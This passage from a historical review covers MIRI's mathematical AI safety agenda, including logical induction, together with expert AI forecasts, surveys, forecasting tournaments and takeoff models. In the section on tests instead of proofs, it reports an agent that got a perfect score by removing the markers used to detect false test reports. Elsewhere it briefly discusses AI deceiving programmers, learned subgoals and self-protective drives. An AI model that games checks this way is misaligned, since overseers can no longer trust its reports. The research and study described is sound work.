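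They chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with safety more than with AI in general. They left out the verification of ordinary programs, for example, because many computer scientists already worked on it. They also looked for problems that people couldn't safely leave to an AI, such as how to design an AI that has no reason to deceive its programmers, because an AI that did have such a reason would be a poor choice for that work.

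### Logical induction

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate logical uncertainty with a box containing a complicated machine, which takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not someone who has the full plans and no time to trace the ball's path, because it assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. Similarly, a sensible person would give a one in ten chance that some very distant digit of π is a 7, but the ordinary rules require a probability of 0 or 1 because the digit follows from the definition of π.

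Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a solution in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the probability of a mathematical statement as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, a theorem prover produces more results and the market sets new prices.

A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell at any given prices. The time it takes to decide can grow only polynomially with the number of the day. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. (A value is possible if the results announced so far don't rule it out.) A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader can exploit it.

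Suppose the market prices A at 30 cents and "not A" at 50 cents. A trader who buys both spends 80 cents and is certain to receive $1. If the market kept making such mistakes, the trader could make unlimited profits without risk, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making them. The same applies to prices that ignore a pattern. Suppose half the digits of π are even. If the market always charged 40 cents for a share in "this digit is even", a trader who kept buying would gain an average of 10 cents a share.

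From this one condition, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a long list of results, including these:

- The price of each statement settles down to a limit, and the limits obey the laws of probability.
- If a fast program writes out a series of provable statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the price of φₙ on day *n* approaches $1. This holds even if the proofs take far longer to find than the market has had.
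- If no fast trader can find a pattern in a series of statements, their prices approach the proportion that are true. For distant digits of π that seem random, the probability of a 7 approaches 10%.
- The market becomes confident that its theorem prover's axioms lead to no contradiction within *n* symbols, for larger and larger *n*. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because each statement is about a finite number of proofs.
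- The market learns to trust its own future prices. Roughly, if it supposes that its price for a statement will later be above 70 cents, it now values the statement at about 70 cents or more.

This trust in future prices is a weaker version of the step that Löb's theorem blocks. But it covers only the same market's later beliefs, while an AI also has to judge whether a redesigned successor will act well.

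To show that a logical inductor exists, the paper combines all possible traders into one. On day *n* the combined trader includes the first *n* traders, each with a limited budget so that their total losses are limited too. The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. It can raise the price of anything the trader wants to buy and lower the price of anything it wants to sell. Because traders' orders must change smoothly with the prices, a standard theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, so no trader can.

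The algorithm finds these prices by trial and error, which makes it far too slow to use. With just 20 statements and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible price lists. The real algorithm must handle more statements and finer prices each day, and must also run all the traders. The guarantees are about the long run and don't give a day by which the market's answer to a particular question will be good.

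### Open Philanthropy's review

By 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, four times as much as in 2011. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was now executive director, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and began by reviewing its research. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a proof system can reason about itself.

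Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The advisers were Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Dewey, the former Singularity Institute associate, spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet published it.

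The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which one reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the five results combined to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which looks much more likely now than it did in 2016.

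The verdict calls for some caution. MIRI chose results it considered particularly noteworthy, but the selection leaned somewhat towards newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to judge what additional researchers would contribute. All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a rival agenda based on machine learning. MIRI (2016) says Open Philanthropy had expressed an interest in that agenda. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most favourable. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. That may have been right, but if so, an outsider had no practical way to tell whether the research was going well.

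Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 because it thought its own judgement might be wrong, and because it valued MIRI's early work on how to give AI the right goals and its success in drawing people into the field. In 2012, by contrast, Karnofsky had explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy added about $2.65 million over two years.

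### Whether real AI would face these problems

MIRI's case began with the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which researchers used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Evolution instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the features thought relevant would have missed this. A superhuman AI might find stranger solutions, and a mistake could be catastrophic, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted both good test results and a theory of why a design should work.

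MIRI's researchers also took a lesson from computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could really play chess, because one move doesn't follow from another by necessity as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play in principle, by searching a tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to search, but programmers could then see what a practical program had to approximate. MIRI's researchers hoped to provide a similar starting point for general intelligence.

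*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI had recently succeeded because researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. A trained neural network doesn't prove theorems to approve its next version, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from approving one. People also predict their own behaviour fairly well without proofs. Even where proof is useful, programmers get around many theoretical limits by writing programs that are easy to check, and an AI could likewise choose successors that are easy to check.

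The point about easily checked programs doesn't address MIRI's problem, because the agent in the tiling paper can't approve even an exact copy of itself. The point about neural networks is harder to answer. Fallenstein and Soares admitted that formal logic was an unrealistic way to reason about the physical world. They expected an AI to use it when it needed very high confidence in a piece of code, and they argued that related paradoxes would affect other methods too.

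An AI that changes itself very often needs high confidence in each change. Suppose it makes a billion changes and wants a 99% chance that none of them corrupts its goals. The risk from each must be no more than about one in 100 billion, which nobody could establish by ordinary judgement. This figure assumes that no one can undo a mistake and that the AI makes a huge number of changes without help. So far, AI companies have replaced their models a few times a year, and people test each one before release, so a company can accept much weaker evidence. Something like proof would become necessary if AI systems began to redesign themselves too quickly for people to check.

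### MIRI's change of direction

In May 2016 MIRI added a second agenda based on machine learning, but its best-known later work continued the first. Garrabrant and Abram Demski's *Embedded Agency*, published as a series of illustrated posts in 2018 and as a paper in 2019, presents the earlier problems as consequences of an agent being part of the world it acts on. Its character Alexei plays a video game from outside. He can consider everything that might happen in the game, and the game can affect his mind only through what he sees. Another character, Emmy, lives inside her world, which is larger than she is and made of the same material. As MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains, a complete model of Emmy's world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head".

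*Embedded Agency* groups an agent's trust in its successor with people's trust in an AI, since in both cases a weaker mind depends on a stronger one. It also considers whether an agent's search for good plans might produce subprograms with goals of their own. That worry applies directly to neural networks, because training is a search for programs that perform well. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, developed the idea, and many researchers who experiment on neural networks have since taken it up.

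MIRI had meanwhile begun another line of research in 2017 and kept most of it secret. In December 2020 it announced that this effort had largely failed and that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to continue. Outsiders could learn little from the failure because they had not seen the work. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had come to think that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the development of more powerful AI. The remaining researchers on its original mathematical agenda left that year to work independently.

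Some of them kept working on the original problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. They credit Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents who reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. They sketch basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

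### Tests instead of proofs

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would raise its expected utility. Such proofs are almost impossible to find for a complex system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, describes an AI coding agent that tests its changes instead of proving that they will help. The agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, an agent rewrites a copy of its own program, and the system tries the new version on a set of coding problems. The system keeps versions that still work, even if they score worse than the versions they were made from, because a poor version sometimes leads to a better one.

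After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, had risen from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same, so this was a limited kind of self-improvement. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false reports.

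In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program that checks an agent's changes to itself can accept every change for the better and reject every change for the worse. Suppose a new version of an agent runs the check on itself, then works badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. Either verdict would then be wrong. Adding randomness or keeping the check secret doesn't remove the limit, although secrecy makes it harder for an agent to find a version that defeats the check.

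A check can give both guarantees if it only has to measure performance on a fixed test with a time limit. It runs each new version and compares the scores. A version that tried to run the whole check on itself would run out of time. But higher test scores don't always mean a better agent. Suppose an agent can do all 20 tasks on a test, but too slowly to finish any within the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough at one task to score a point, but leaves it unable to do another. After ten updates it scores 10, but can do only 10 of the tasks. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

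They also prove that a check like the Gödel machine's, which accepts only changes with a valid proof, must miss infinitely many improvements. That may be acceptable if proofs become easy enough to find. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) suggests that language models could propose changes with proofs, while a small, trusted program checks the proofs. One example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules. It accepts a new rule under which "2 3 4" means 2 × 3 × 4, because the proof shows that everything that worked before still gives the same answer. It rejects a change that would double every number it returns.

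The checking rules can change too, but only if another checker one level up verifies the change, so no checker has to verify itself. The proofs are possible because someone has stated exactly what must stay the same, which nobody has yet done for the aims of a neural network.

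## Past predictions, expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, 2011 to 2026

People mostly relied on experts to predict when self-modifying agents would be built, since the mathematics of such agents gave no indication. By 2012 the Singularity Institute was checking how reliable the experts' predictions were. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the institute and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

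### The prediction database

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year to make them comparable. Armstrong took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the stated year if someone gave a year with a 50% chance. A few people had predicted only a partial AI or only a superhuman one, and he used their dates unchanged.

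The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations for such poor results. One is the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law were true, older people would also expect a shorter wait. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis by the small Berkeley research group AI Impacts, gives the correlation between age and expected wait as −0.017, which is practically zero.

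The other explanation is that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to check the prediction during their careers. This explanation fit the predictions better than the first. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala considered this weak evidence of a bias.

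There is also an innocent explanation for forecasts that always place AI 20 years away. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will keep naming a median date 20 years ahead until something changes that yearly chance. But anyone who reasons this way is admitting that they know very little about when AI will come.

According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, a mistake produced another often-quoted result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. About 34% of those counted as experts and 39% of the others had chosen a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" as one for whether the person was an expert, which the spreadsheet did not record. An AI researcher who explained his reasons could therefore count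 as a non-expert, and Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups.

Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong calculated new figures. He separated researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, from other AI researchers.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
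| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. Both groups are small. People are also more likely to work on AGI if they already think it is close, so the difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more.

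People who expect AI soon may also be more likely to say so publicly. MIRI pointed out that this probably biased the database. When AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey dates tended to be roughly a decade later.

### When to trust an expert

Psychologists have found that experts tend to judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly, can divide it into parts and soon find out whether they were right. Someone predicting the arrival of AI faces a unique event and may never get any feedback. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) asked how well these findings would have helped people judge five well-known predictions when they were new.

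In 1955 four scientists, including Claude Shannon, proposed a summer of AI research at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They knew as much about computers as anyone, and they had divided the problem sensibly into parts. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and that early successes would lead to disappointment. A sensible reader would have trusted the scientists over Dreyfus and been wrong, at least for the next few decades. But Dreyfus went too far when he suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits.

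Armstrong and colleagues measured Kurzweil's track record by splitting the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and asking nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers rated 42% of the statements they assessed as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. That is impressive if the predictions were as specific as Armstrong and colleagues thought. But a review that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108, which suggests that he was not learning much from his mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues advised paying more attention to his model of steadily improving computers than to his personal judgement.

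The remaining two cases were arguments with no dates. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Armstrong and colleagues drew a testable claim from his reasoning, though Searle wasn't predicting what machines could do. They inferred that a program doesn't understand blocks just because one of its symbols is labelled "block", so AI built from such symbols would fail. Researchers had largely abandoned that approach by the 1990s. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that an AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself and gather resources. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that an AI *could* develop such drives, but thought Omohundro needed further assumptions to show that it *would*.

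They advised preferring a forecast from an explicit model, such as The Uncertain Future, to an expert's unexplained opinion, and looking for precise predictions and a good record. They also suggested imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have worked. Moore's law passes this test fairly well because it continued to hold through several changes of technology. Hanson's growth modes do worse, since a different climate or less coal in Europe could easily have changed when farming and industry began. The test shows which assumptions a model depends on, but a model that fails it may still predict the future correctly.

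### Surveys of researchers

Surveys can reach people who would never publish a prediction, but the early ones still drew heavily on enthusiasts. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed people at an AGI conference in 2009 and got a median date of 2040 for human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom did the same at a conference in Oxford in 2011 and got a median of 2050.

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, with 170 replies. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of these came from the hundred most cited AI researchers, while 72 came from people at an AGI conference. The choice of conference matters, because when Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), those at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner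 and were more certain.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues avoided this problem by choosing whom to survey based on their publications. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they wrote in 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They repeated the survey in 2022. In 2023 they extended it to six conferences and journals, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

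| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI by | AI far better than people within 2 / 30 years of that | Explosive technological progress within 2 / 30 years of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 | 10% / 75% | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 10% / 50% | 20% / 80% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 10% / 60% | 20% / 80% |
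| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 10% / 60% | 20% / 80% |

A low response rate would distort the results if the people who replied held unusual views. In 2023 Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered $50 for completing the survey, so that people with strong opinions about AI would be less likely to dominate the responses. They looked for signs of this bias and found none large enough to matter much.

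The date in the table for each of Grace's surveys comes from an average of all the responses, which is not quite the same as a typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If half the respondents were sure that AI would arrive in the 2030s and the other half were sure that it would arrive after 2100, the average would reach 50% around 2040 and stay there for sixty years, although no respondent had made a forecast like that.

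Grace and colleagues also asked directly about an intelligence explosion, describing the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. The median respondent did not, however, expect a takeoff within two years.

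These answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although language models improved greatly and the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys. Faster progress towards human-level AI may be no evidence about what comes after it. But few respondents are likely to have studied the returns to intelligence, and they may have been expressing the same general uncertainty each time.

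### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues got the 2047 forecast by asking people when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a different group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

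| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups answered differently. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that no disaster would interrupt science. Those asked about occupations had first considered several examples, including surgeons and lorry drivers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon brings to mind hands, patients and hospitals, whereas "every task" is so abstract that people can easily skip over the details. Some people may also have ignored the instruction to consider only feasibility and estimated when machines would replace everyone in practice.

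A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within a set number of years. In 2023, respondents given the first wording put human-level AI 17 years away, and those given the second put it 34 years away. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the figures a year earlier were 29 and 46. The published forecasts weight the two halves equally, but nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers.

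If a few words can move a date by decades, most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out on the spot. A policy that would be right if the date were 2047 but wrong if it were 2116 shouldn't be based on either answer. Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording of each question stays the same. From 2022 to 2023, the date moved closer under every wording, which is good evidence that researchers had become more confident of rapid progress.

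Questions about disaster are even more sensitive to how they are asked. Grace and colleagues report a median probability of 5% that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. They also cite a related study of college graduates, whose estimates of the risk from AI fell by a factor of almost a million when the researchers first listed the odds of some rare events. The effect may be weaker on AI researchers, who are more used to small probabilities.

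### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of short-term predictions, and 89 experts on various dangers to humanity. They forecast alone at first and then in teams. Unlike survey respondents, they could win prizes for accuracy, as well as for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

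Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts how experts and superforecasters failed to converge, although the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to a common view. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. They searched together for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither side moved far towards the other.

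By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
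| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The experts did better on all four questions, giving the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Together, the four results are closer to a single ratio of about three to one in the experts' favour than to the 65 to 1 or so obtained by multiplying the ratios. Multiplying them would be valid only if the questions were independent, and they are far from independent because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models affected all of them.

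Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts on climate technology were too optimistic. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists generally expect more progress in their own field than other people do, and in AI they happened to be less wrong than the superforecasters.

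Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, but both rules would miss an intelligence explosion.

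The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose forecasts of long-term risk to trust, but they found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk by 2100. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

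One reason may be that the disagreement isn't mainly about the near future. Two people can expect AI to get the same test scores next year and still disagree about how it will have changed society by 2060. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it differ over how technology has changed the world and how far ahead anyone can usefully look.

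### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. Each month the institute puts new questions to computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The short intervals let it score some answers quickly and see when people change their minds. The eighth survey was the first to repeat a question from the panel's initial survey, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

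Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. A reader objected that the question had actually asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

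In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions of the best score an AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks.

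### Dated forecasts and the AI of 2026

Forecasts about mathematics allow the clearest comparison. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for a top journal within 22 years, and of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. In August and September 2025, the experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

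Less than a year after that survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November the newsletter Understanding AI reported, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Grace's question ruled out human help, and Alpöge guided Claude for part of the way, but the forecast of 2050 was still far too late.

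In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", progress that comes reliably from work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. They argued that people can forecast grind fairly well, but that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. In their view, if AI needed insights of that kind, nobody could predict when it would arrive either. They were right that forecasters would do badly. The distinction has become less clear, however, because companies improved their models partly by adding data and computing power, which is grind, and the models then produced mathematical ideas.

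The researchers surveyed in 2023 also got the order wrong. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house five years before it could prove publishable theorems, but the theorems came first. This mistake fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Armstrong and colleagues had described the paradox and thought it had misled the scientists at Dartmouth, who saw computers doing difficult calculations and assumed that ordinary language would be simpler.

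The forecasts for human-level AI can't be scored yet. Machines can't yet do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the 2023 survey gave only a 10% chance that they would by 2027. Recent forecasts have mostly put progress too late, which is a reason to expect human-level AI before 2047, the year by which the survey gave it a 50% chance. But the early optimists put progress too early, and a forecaster who corrected for their mistakes in 2022 by predicting later dates would have been less accurate.

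## Estimating the feedback loop from data, 2013 to 2026

Surveys record what researchers expect of an intelligence explosion. Another approach is to measure how fast research has improved software and how much research that took. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* presents a first attempt, from 2013, as a way to better understand the returns Yudkowsky had written about that year.

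### Six kinds of algorithm

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined areas where progress is easy to measure. Grace collected competition results, ratings and records, including 190,074 timings from contests between programs that solve logic problems. Where both software and computers had improved, she took the total progress and subtracted a rough estimate of what faster computers had contributed.

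| Problem | Improvement | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year in competitions | Not estimated |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year | About half |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Planning with whole-number quantities (mixed integer programming) | Speed doubled each year | None, since the hardware was the same |
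| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

Overall, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Improvement was fairly smooth over periods of several years, which is more consistent with Hanson's view that progress comes from many small advances than with the idea of one team leaping ahead.

Grace warned that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly, so her sample may overstate the rate of progress. She added that the choice of scale can make the same progress look fast or slow, as with chess ratings. She suggested measuring progress and effort on the same scale to find out whether self-improvement would speed up. But she had little data on effort, because it is hard to know how many people worked on a chess program or how much they borrowed from others.

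The machine learning figures in her report stop just as deep learning was taking off, as AI Impacts later noted. The report quotes an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun about an image recognition contest in October 2012, in which Geoffrey Hinton's team got 15% of images wrong while everyone else got 25% wrong. LeCun wrote that the method was an old one of his own. He credited the win to a very efficient version for graphics chips, which let the team train a network in about a week and try out many tricks. It is hard to separate the contributions of software and hardware to such an advance, and the same difficulty affects every later estimate.

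### Cotra's and Davidson's models

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy drew on Grace's data in a 2020 draft report on when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation needed to train such an AI by comparing the training with biological processes. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, if a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, to about 10⁴¹, if training had to repeat all of evolution. She then projected how quickly computing would become cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

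The date can't be checked yet, but one of the inputs can. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The research group Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models. Over five years, that reduces the computation needed about 180-fold, compared with fourfold if it halves every two and a half years. The two rates aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI measured the computation needed to repeat what a model could already do, and Cotra had deliberately chosen slower rates because reaching a new level of ability might be harder. Even so, her assumption now looks too cautious.

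Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, added the feedback loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, companies invest more as AI becomes more useful, and AI takes over a growing share of the research on chips and software. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, measured by its economic value, to AI that could do all of it. His median estimate was about three years.

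Davidson's central guess was that the second kind of AI would need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as the first, counting better algorithms as extra computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these trends would close the gap in about three and a half years without any help from AI. The forecast of a fast takeoff therefore depends less on the feedback loop than one might expect and more on the size of the gap, which is a guess. Nobody measures the share of cognitive work that AI could do, so it is hard to say whether Davidson's three years have begun.

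### When software improvement speeds up

Because chip factories take years to build, later researchers focused on a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Davidson presented a simple model of this in a 2025 report for Forethought.

Suppose that AI can do all the work of AI research. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let *Q* be all the research done so far. The model has one important number, *r*, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If *A* and *Q* both start at 1, then

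A = Q^r

The rest follows in a few steps:

1. To double *A*, the researchers must multiply *Q* by 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before it.
3. But there are now twice as many researchers to do that work.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

If *r* is more than 1, this ratio is less than 1 and progress speeds up. If *r* is less than 1, the difficulty of the work grows faster than the workforce, and progress fades. The number plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*, except that researchers can estimate it from past research.

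Eth and Davidson imagine that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The model then gives these results:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in days | Gain in efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% as long | 30, 36, 42, 50 | About 120-fold |
| 1 | Equally long | 30, 30, 30, 30 | About 4,600-fold |
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 30, 27, 24, 21 | No limit after nine months |

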